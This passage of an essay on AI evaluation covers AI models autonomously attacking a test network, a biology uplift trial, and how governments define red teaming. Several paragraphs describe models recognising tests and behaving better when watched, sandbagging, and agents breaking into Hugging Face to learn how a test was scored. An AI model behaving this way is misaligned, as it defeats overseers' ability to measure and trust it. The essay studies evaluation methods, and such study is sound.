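- The institute switched off a group of Windows security features, including one that protects passwords, because they worked badly in the simulation.
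- The computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services that they should have had to work their way towards.

Most of these conditions made the attack easier, but some could have made it harder. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a small network also gives an attacker fewer ways in, and that the models had no internet access. The institute describes the results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

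The absence of defenders matters most for anyone trying to predict real attacks. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that a red team from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, got into both organisations it tested. A water facility quickly isolated the intruders and stopped them from going further, but a government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. Zero Energy cannot show how often the models would have got past the water facility's staff.

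The result also bears on OpenAI's formal threshold for the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. A tester would need results from many systems to establish the first ability, but one good demonstration could be enough to establish the second. The institute says its findings support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

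Whether Zero Energy was a hardened target is a judgement of the kind Pinch described. A security manager could reasonably say it was not, because a router was misconfigured and password protection was switched off. The institute has a good answer, which is that the models still had to defeat the remaining protections. They did so by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which the institute had never seen a model do on its ranges.

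Other tests of GPT-6 Astra produced results that people could quote for either side. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the model got a perfect score on the public benchmark ExploitBench. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, reports that it solved none of the "Elite" challenges in a test on real software and hardware. It solved 30 percent of the "Medium" challenges and 39 percent of the "Hard" ones, so the labels may not be a good guide to what is difficult for a model. The perfect score shows that the model's ability is at least as high as ExploitBench can measure. Its failure to solve any Elite challenges suggests a limit, but only for the effort that Irregular put in.

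### A trial and a threshold

Frontier models have outscored experts on written tests of laboratory biology, raising fears that they could help a novice make a biological weapon. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this ability carries over to a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks, without instructions or supervision. Together the tasks resembled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, but with a virus not known to cause disease.

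All participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen group of 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Four of the 77 (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people (6.6 percent) who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant.

The companies had already treated some of the same models as possibly dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-5 in August, though it said it had no definitive evidence of this danger. Participants could use Claude Opus 4 from the start of the trial and GPT-5 for the last two weeks.

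The trial and the companies' decisions are compatible, despite appearing to conflict, because they used different burdens of proof. Anthropic and OpenAI would restrict a model unless they could rule out serious help to a novice, while Hong and colleagues would report an effect only if they could distinguish it from chance. If a model helps a little, or helps a few people a lot, the companies could be unable to rule out serious help and the researchers could be unable to distinguish the effect from chance.

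The trial also had less statistical power than its designers had intended. They had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but far fewer did. As a result, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing, which here means a rise from 6.6 to about 12.3 percent.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that people with AI models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit, but a very large benefit is unlikely. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and mastered growing cells about six days sooner.

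It is hard to separate the limits of the models from the limits of the people using them. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences in one task, which a novice would be unlikely to notice. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more practice might not have helped much. (The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies founded, helped to fund the trial, though funders had no authority over the design.)

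This trial is much better evidence of what an average novice could do with a chatbot in mid-2025 than any written test is. It is poor evidence of what a trained biologist could do with a model from late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

### When a model fails the test

A model that fails a test of a dangerous ability may lack that ability, or the testers may not have brought it out. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, different prompts or a larger allowance of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

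Too few attempts can have the same effect. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, the easier range with a planted route. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 30 percent, a team that tried only three times would have had a 34 percent chance of seeing no success, and might have reported that no model could complete the range. But repeated attempts at a long task are expensive. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 300 runs would cost nearly $130,000.

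More money and more attempts can overcome weak elicitation, but they help much less when a model recognises tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of real situations and of tests it doesn't recognise, but never in the 90 percent of tests it does recognise. Testers will then see misbehaviour in only 0.2 percent of trials on average. In 300 trials they have a 55 percent chance of seeing none, in which case they would conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent. With a million trials they would measure the 0.2 percent precisely, but the rate in real situations would still be ten times higher.

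This appears to be a practical problem. Anthropic acknowledged the risk in its August report, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to work out how their test was scored. Recognising a test does no harm if the model behaves as it always does. But in 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to use to recognise tests, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests.

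Weak elicitation and test recognition make a model look safer than it is. A dangerous ability found in a test is usually real, even if the conditions were artificial, so positive results deserve more trust than negative ones.

### What a negative result is worth

It would still be wrong to ignore negative results. Their value depends on how likely the test was to find the problem if the problem was there:

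odds after the test = odds before × (chance of finding nothing if the problem exists)/(chance of finding nothing if it does not)

Suppose a team thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous ability, and its test never raises a false alarm. If the test would detect the ability 90 percent of the time, finding nothing reduces the probability that the model has it from 50 percent to about 9 percent. If the test would detect it only 30 percent of the time, the probability falls to about 41 percent. In either case, the team could truthfully write that it tested for the ability and did not find it.

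Testers can learn something about their chance of detecting a problem by checking whether their method finds one they know is there. Marks and colleagues did this by planting a hidden objective for auditors to find. Laboratory scientists call this a positive control. The Astra models served as one for the Zero Energy range. Before they succeeded, Sol could have failed because the range was impossible. Their success under similar conditions makes it more likely that Sol lacked the skill or needed much more help. Even the underpowered biology trial gave a reason to doubt that mid-2025 chatbots made novices several times as likely to succeed.

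Defenders of negative results can also argue that if a failure to find danger never counted as evidence of safety, no regulator could approve a medicine or an aircraft. Downer quotes the historian Edward Constant's remark that "most of our stuff works most of the time". Airliners appear to be as reliable as their certifiers predict, even though tests that fire sixteen birds from a cannon imitate a flock poorly.

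Downer replies that tests are not the main reason for aviation's success. Airlines fly large numbers of nearly identical aircraft, manufacturers change their designs cautiously, and engineers learn from long experience in service which predictions they can trust. Nuclear reactors are too few and too varied to provide the same experience, so Downer thinks people should be much less confident in predictions about them.

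Hundreds of millions of people use the popular chatbots, so common failures soon come to light, as they do with airliners. But AI designs change too quickly for engineers to rely on long experience. Thesis9 reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, which it expected to remain difficult for some time, and that models solved it the first time the institute used it. Sol's failures on the range did not predict what a model released a few months later could do. Nor can anyone wait for experience with a model in use to reveal how often it contributes to a catastrophe.

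The reply is also strong where testers do not know how likely their tests are to detect what they are looking for. METR had this doubt about Anthropic's methods in October. Negative results are most useful when testers have tried hard to draw out an ability, have a positive control and limit their claim to one model over a short period. They are least useful as evidence that a model will never misbehave when it thinks nobody is checking.

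Some companies now act on this uncertainty before they have a positive result. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said its preliminary test results were strong enough that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for cybersecurity. Its later rating and the institute's findings supported that caution. The same approach in biology led companies to restrict models that gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory. A company that restricts every model it cannot clear will sometimes refuse legitimate requests from biologists and security staff for no benefit, and test results cannot determine how many of these refusals are acceptable.

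## Who writes the definitions: governments, standards bodies and testing institutes

Governments have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and they need words with fairly definite meanings to write that decision into a rule. In October 2023, the White House made the first major attempt to define one of the borrowed words for AI.

### Biden's definition of red teaming

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". It added that dedicated red teams usually do this work, using "adversarial methods" to look for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", undesirable behaviour, limitations and risks from misuse.

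The terms "vulnerabilities" and "adversarial methods" come from security, as does the concern with misuse. Machine learning researchers look for harmful outputs and unexpected behaviour when they prompt a model, and "discriminatory" reflects the work of social scientists who had examined algorithms for bias. The order also expected that testers would often work in a controlled environment and with the developer, which is almost the opposite of how a network red team attacks a live organisation.

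The order's definition of AI red teaming remained mostly loose, although Star had warned that officials tend to give shared words stricter meanings. Under the definition, red teams "most often" do the work, so a test with no adversary could also qualify. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy contrasted this with the usual security definitions, including one from NIST, the US standards agency, which centre on imitating an attack. The order also required NIST to write guidelines for AI red teaming, so the agency became responsible for two meanings of the term.

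Some readers narrowed the definition again without saying so. In a document about NIST's guidelines, Carnegie Mellon University (2024) paraphrased it as a structured testing effort "using adversarial methods". Checking whether an airline's chatbot gives ordinary customers the right refund policy would fit the order's wording but hardly the paraphrase.

The order directed NIST to create "guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities" without defining these other borrowed terms, although it did define "watermarking" and "testbed".

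### A duty to report, and its end

The order also required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies building "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Companies had to report how their models performed in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance, and what they had done to meet safety objectives. Until officials set better criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

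Until NIST wrote that guidance, the order required companies to report test results on four subjects: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Discrimination was part of the definition but not on this list. Companies had to report only tests they had "conducted", so a company that had never tested for self-replication had nothing to report on it.

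The AI entrepreneur Gary Marcus, quoted in Defense One (2023), complained that companies would only have to share internal results, "no matter how bad the risks might be". He was right that a bad result did not block a release. Still, officials would have received information that companies could otherwise withhold, and NIST's guidance might eventually have made the reports comparable.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Commerce had proposed a rule for regular reports the previous September but had not completed it. A second Trump order, printed in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, gave instructions for carrying out the revocation. It kept Biden's definition of artificial intelligence because that definition comes from a statute. Biden's definition of red teaming did not, but a weaker version survived in NIST's July 2024 guidance on generative AI, which describes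 red teaming as exercises that testers often run in controlled settings with developers.

Trump's June 2026 order on vetting frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, borrows another word, "benchmarking". It calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to assess models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Unlike the shared benchmarks of machine learning, this process is secret, though the government may share its assessments with developers.

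Officials finished the accompanying framework in August without disclosing the document, its metrics or its starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) later reported that the framework was still unpublished. Secrecy guards against contamination, and a list of hacking tasks might help attackers, but DARPA hid only the recordings in its speech recognition tests, not the task or the scoring rule. The order rules out mandatory licensing, so even a precise definition of "covered" would not oblige a company to do anything.

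### "Adversarial testing" in Europe

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required any company whose general-purpose model poses systemic risk to evaluate it by state-of-the-art methods, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". The Act defines 68 terms, but not "adversarial testing" or "model evaluation". An annex gives red teaming as an example of adversarial testing. The European duty therefore requires an adversary, whereas under Biden's definition one was usual but not essential.

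Lawmakers left the details to a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts led four working groups, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and elsewhere could comment. Three drafts appeared between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final code followed in July, about two months late. AI developers also had separate workshops with the lead experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that the workshops gave developers privileged access.

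The final code explains "model evaluation" mostly by example, listing question sets, benchmarks, red teaming, trials of how much a model helps people with a task, and other methods. Companies choose the methods that suit the risk. All tests should produce valid and reproducible results, and testers should put enough effort into elicitation and watch for sandbagging. The code standardises how carefully people have to work, much as Grinnell's rules for collecting animals did, and lets each community keep its own kind of test.

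The wording on outside evaluators changed more. The first draft called for sufficient independent expert testing before release. The third still called for outside assessment, except for models similar to ones already assessed this way. The final code lets a company do without outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as a comparable earlier one, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators (for example, through an open call lasting 20 working days) and failed to appoint any.

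The exception for similar models saves effort on minor updates. The other exception is more worrying, because it makes the duty depend on how many evaluators are available, and the company itself searches for them. Brundage and colleagues found a shortage of qualified auditors, so companies may be able to use this exception often and in good faith.

Signing the code is voluntary, though a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

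### Institutes that dropped "safety"

Many of the people who use these words meet at government testing institutes. Britain and the United States both announced an "AI Safety Institute" in November 2023. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, also said that the institute's work would not change.

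The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that national security had been used as a cover for "censorship and regulations" for too long. Paulo Carvao (2025), in an opinion article, took the new name as a sign that innovation, speed and global competition now mattered more than long-term risk and public accountability. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

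Each of them was right about part of the work. The centre would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for dangers to national security. But it would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and guard American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation. In March, Wired had reported that NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the agreement it offered to outside researchers working with the institute. Testing for weapons continued after the change of name, but both the American and British institutes dropped fairness. "Security" arguably describes the work of the British institute, at least, more accurately.

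The American centre soon had to change its name again. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), the order covers websites, reports and policy documents but does not change existing laws. CAISI became CAISSI, and the task list on its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is nearly the same as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

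The two lists don't show what had changed at the centre. It had stopped publishing its research, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The new name did not cause this, because Congress was already asking about the missing reports in August, before the order on super intelligence. The centre had also lost two directors since April, one within days of being hired. Two unnamed former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget is about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's. An institute's publications, staff and budget are better evidence of what it does than its name and list of tasks.

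The new term may also mislead people outside government. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, notes that AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. But American law defines artificial intelligence broadly enough to include a spam filter. A reader who learns that CAISSI evaluates "SI systems" could easily believe that it tests machines cleverer than any person. "Super intelligence" would then be a counterfeit boundary object. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reported that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. In early December, after that deadline had passed, Giella found that the meaning still caused confusion and that some agencies still wrote "AI".

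### A network for measurement

The institutes also meet through an international network, which changed its name too. At its launch, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that "aim to advance AI safety". A year later, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The ten members stayed the same, and the Canadian and Singaporean institutes still have "safety" in their names.

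According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agreed that evaluators should state a purpose before they start, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, report uncertainty, and write headline findings that non-specialists can understand. They left open whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", an account of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm. Some people at the meeting pointed out that evaluators do not always measure risk, for example when they run a model on public benchmarks. This objection is more reasonable in a network for measurement than it would have been in a network of safety institutes, so the new name at least fits a broader idea of what evaluation is for.

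In 2026 the network completed its first guidance document, written for outside evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document's advice on choosing benchmarks, using comparable settings and scoring rules, and elicitation. The guidance builds on a NIST document, AI 800-2, so the American centre's work still shapes shared methods even though its own test reports have stopped.

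Individual institutes took up the open questions. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding details that would help someone build a weapon or repeat a jailbreak. France's advised evaluators with little time or money to establish which decision their results will inform and what result would change it. That would require them to discuss thresholds before testing, as regulators have wanted from the start.

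### From vulnerability to flaw

Shayne Longpre and colleagues took a different approach in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), borrowing a procedure from security but changing its central term. The team included specialists in software security, machine learning, law, social science and policy.

When a researcher finds a vulnerability in ordinary software, established rules cover whom to tell, what to include and how long to wait before publishing. Someone who gets a chatbot to reveal private data may find no suitable address to write to, and may risk losing an account or facing a lawsuit for breaking the terms of use. Longpre and colleagues made three proposals:

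- Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules while testing.
- Companies would accept reports on a wide range of problems and promise not to punish people who test in good faith.
- A coordinating body would pass each report to everybody it affects.

They preferred "flaw" to "vulnerability" because the reports would also cover bias, dangerous advice and other problems that need no attacker. Security specialists commonly define a vulnerability as a condition that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. A flaw need not involve security, but it still breaks some policy or causes an undesirable effect.

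The security procedure for reporting flaws needed two adjustments to work for AI. A software bug usually appears whenever someone repeats the right steps, but a model may give a harmful answer once in 50 attempts, so the form includes a question about how common the flaw is, which adds something like a failure rate to the security report. And because one jailbreak often works on several companies' models, telling a single developer is not enough.

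The form would be a standardised boundary object, more likely to succeed than a shared definition of red teaming. The person who finds a flaw and the engineer who fixes it could both check the contents for themselves. The form would not end arguments about what counts as misbehaviour, like the one over Fable 5. It can include a field for the policy the model violated, but someone must already have written that policy. The paper also only proposes its forms, and reports no trial showing that they lead to faster repairs.

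Part of the idea appeared in Europe's code of practice a few months later. Signatories promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as following the company's published policy on disclosing vulnerabilities.

### A tool for the sandbox

The AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox for supervised trials of AI systems. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool to help the participants understand one another. Developers often struggle to turn legal requirements into engineering tasks, while some national authorities have little or no technical expertise. Interpreting even a clear number takes both legal and technical knowledge. For example, 99 percent accuracy may be fine for a security camera's alerts but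 unacceptable for a car that has to detect pedestrians.

A company uses the tool to describe its system and the system's purpose, and to pick suitable tests and checklists from a catalogue. The results appear on a dashboard that developers, testers and regulators can see and comment on, and the software then compiles a report. Landa-Oregi and colleagues call this a boundary negotiating artifact, something people use to work out what a shared object means while they still disagree about it.

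They designed it in three rounds. They first described the concept to ten people at a technology event, and only the technical ones really understood it. They then showed a prototype to 40 people at a festival in Cannes and to 60 more at a workshop that included regulators, but it was still too technical. Some participants pointed out that lower-risk systems might need only a checklist, and that not every company could classify its own system. The third version added checklists and a form for describing the system. The team presented it to 30 people in one session and discussed it individually with another 40. The team reports that both technical and non-technical users liked it.

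This is weak evidence that the tool works. The researchers relied on informal discussions and their own notes, and did not measure whether regulators and developers understood each other better afterwards. They acknowledge that nobody has used the tool in a live sandbox. The early failures are more informative than the later approval. The researchers wanted to create common ground but began with something only engineers could follow, and they learned this by showing it to other people. Committees that write definitions seldom test them on readers in this way.

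At the end of a sandbox, the authority gives the company written proof that it took part. The tool also does not address the risk that a customer could mistake this document for approval, much as Charter did with the "proof" of the VIPER chip.

### Standards and state laws

Formal standards for AI testing are still incomplete. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission published a vocabulary for AI in 2022 and an overview of testing AI systems in 2025, and have been working on a separate document about red teaming. In July 2025, NIST released an outline for a possible standard on "testing, evaluation, verification and validation". Engineers have long distinguished verification, which shows that a system meets its stated requirements, from validation, which shows that it suits its intended use. For example, a chatbot that refuses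 300 dangerous requests may have met a requirement but could still be unsuitable for lonely teenagers.

NIST also runs its own tests. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme that will grade models on data nobody else has, reviving the arrangement that worked for speech recognition.

American states have passed laws without waiting for these standards. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk, summarise their assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but it does not require them to use outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows a similar model but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

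A 2025 Texas law can protect a company from liability if the company discovers its own violation through "adversarial testing or red-team testing", but it doesn't define either term. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, had a similar defence but tied the terms to NIST's use of them. The Texas law also offers protection to companies that substantially follow NIST's guidance on generative AI. That guidance repeats some wording from Biden's revoked executive order, so the wording now has a small role in Texas law.

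| Text | Test it names | What a company must do | Who decides what the test involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, until January 2025 | AI red-teaming | Report the results of tests it has run | The White House, then NIST |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | Test, document the tests and reduce the risks | The code's drafters, then each company within their rules |
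| US order of June 2026 | Classified benchmarking | Nothing, since taking part is voluntary | Security agencies, in secret |
| California's SB 53 | Assessment of catastrophic risk | Publish its approach and a summary of results | Mostly the company |
| Texas's 2025 law | Adversarial or red-team testing | Nothing, but testing can help its defence | Probably a court, after a dispute |

### The price of a fixed meaning

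A regulator can punish a company for skipping a test only if the duty to run it is reasonably definite. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer facing such a fine would ask what "adversarial testing" requires, and both sides could cite the code in their arguments. A judge would find much less guidance in the Texas law. Common terms also let outsiders compare companies, provided the companies' reports include the same details about methods and not just the same headings.

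Harms outside a definition are easy to neglect. The first draft of Europe's code listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The third moved it to a list of optional risks for companies to consider, and civil society groups and members of the European Parliament protested. Under the final code, companies must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but only four dangers always count as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

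California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to 60 deaths in 60 separate conversations, none of those deaths would meet that definition. California has a separate law for companion chatbots, so legislators had considered such cases, but a frontier developer's published assessments could omit them and still be complete under the catastrophic-risk law.

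Companies also shape the definitions, because they employ many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. Developers had their own workshops on the European code, and a consortium that included AI companies helped NIST with red teaming. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half of the 143 members of the committee writing Europe's AI standards were company employees or consultants. Security specialists lobby as well. The Hacking Policy Council, whose members include many people who test AI systems, sent NIST comments on red teaming.

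Excluding companies would probably produce worse definitions, since officials could easily demand tests that are impossible or meaningless. Companies' influence is more troubling when nobody else can afford to take part. Abdu and Jacobs's complaint that AI benchmarks lack the balanced committees behind real standards is weaker if those committees are unbalanced too. It would help to pay campaigners, safety engineers and independent testers for their time, and to publish the reasons for each change between drafts.

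The European code's treatment of "model evaluation" is the most promising of these attempts. It covers both a biologist's trial and a hacker's attack on a network, and requires both to show that their results are valid. Its list of four dangers will become outdated sooner, and a developer that discovers a fifth has little commercial reason to propose adding it.
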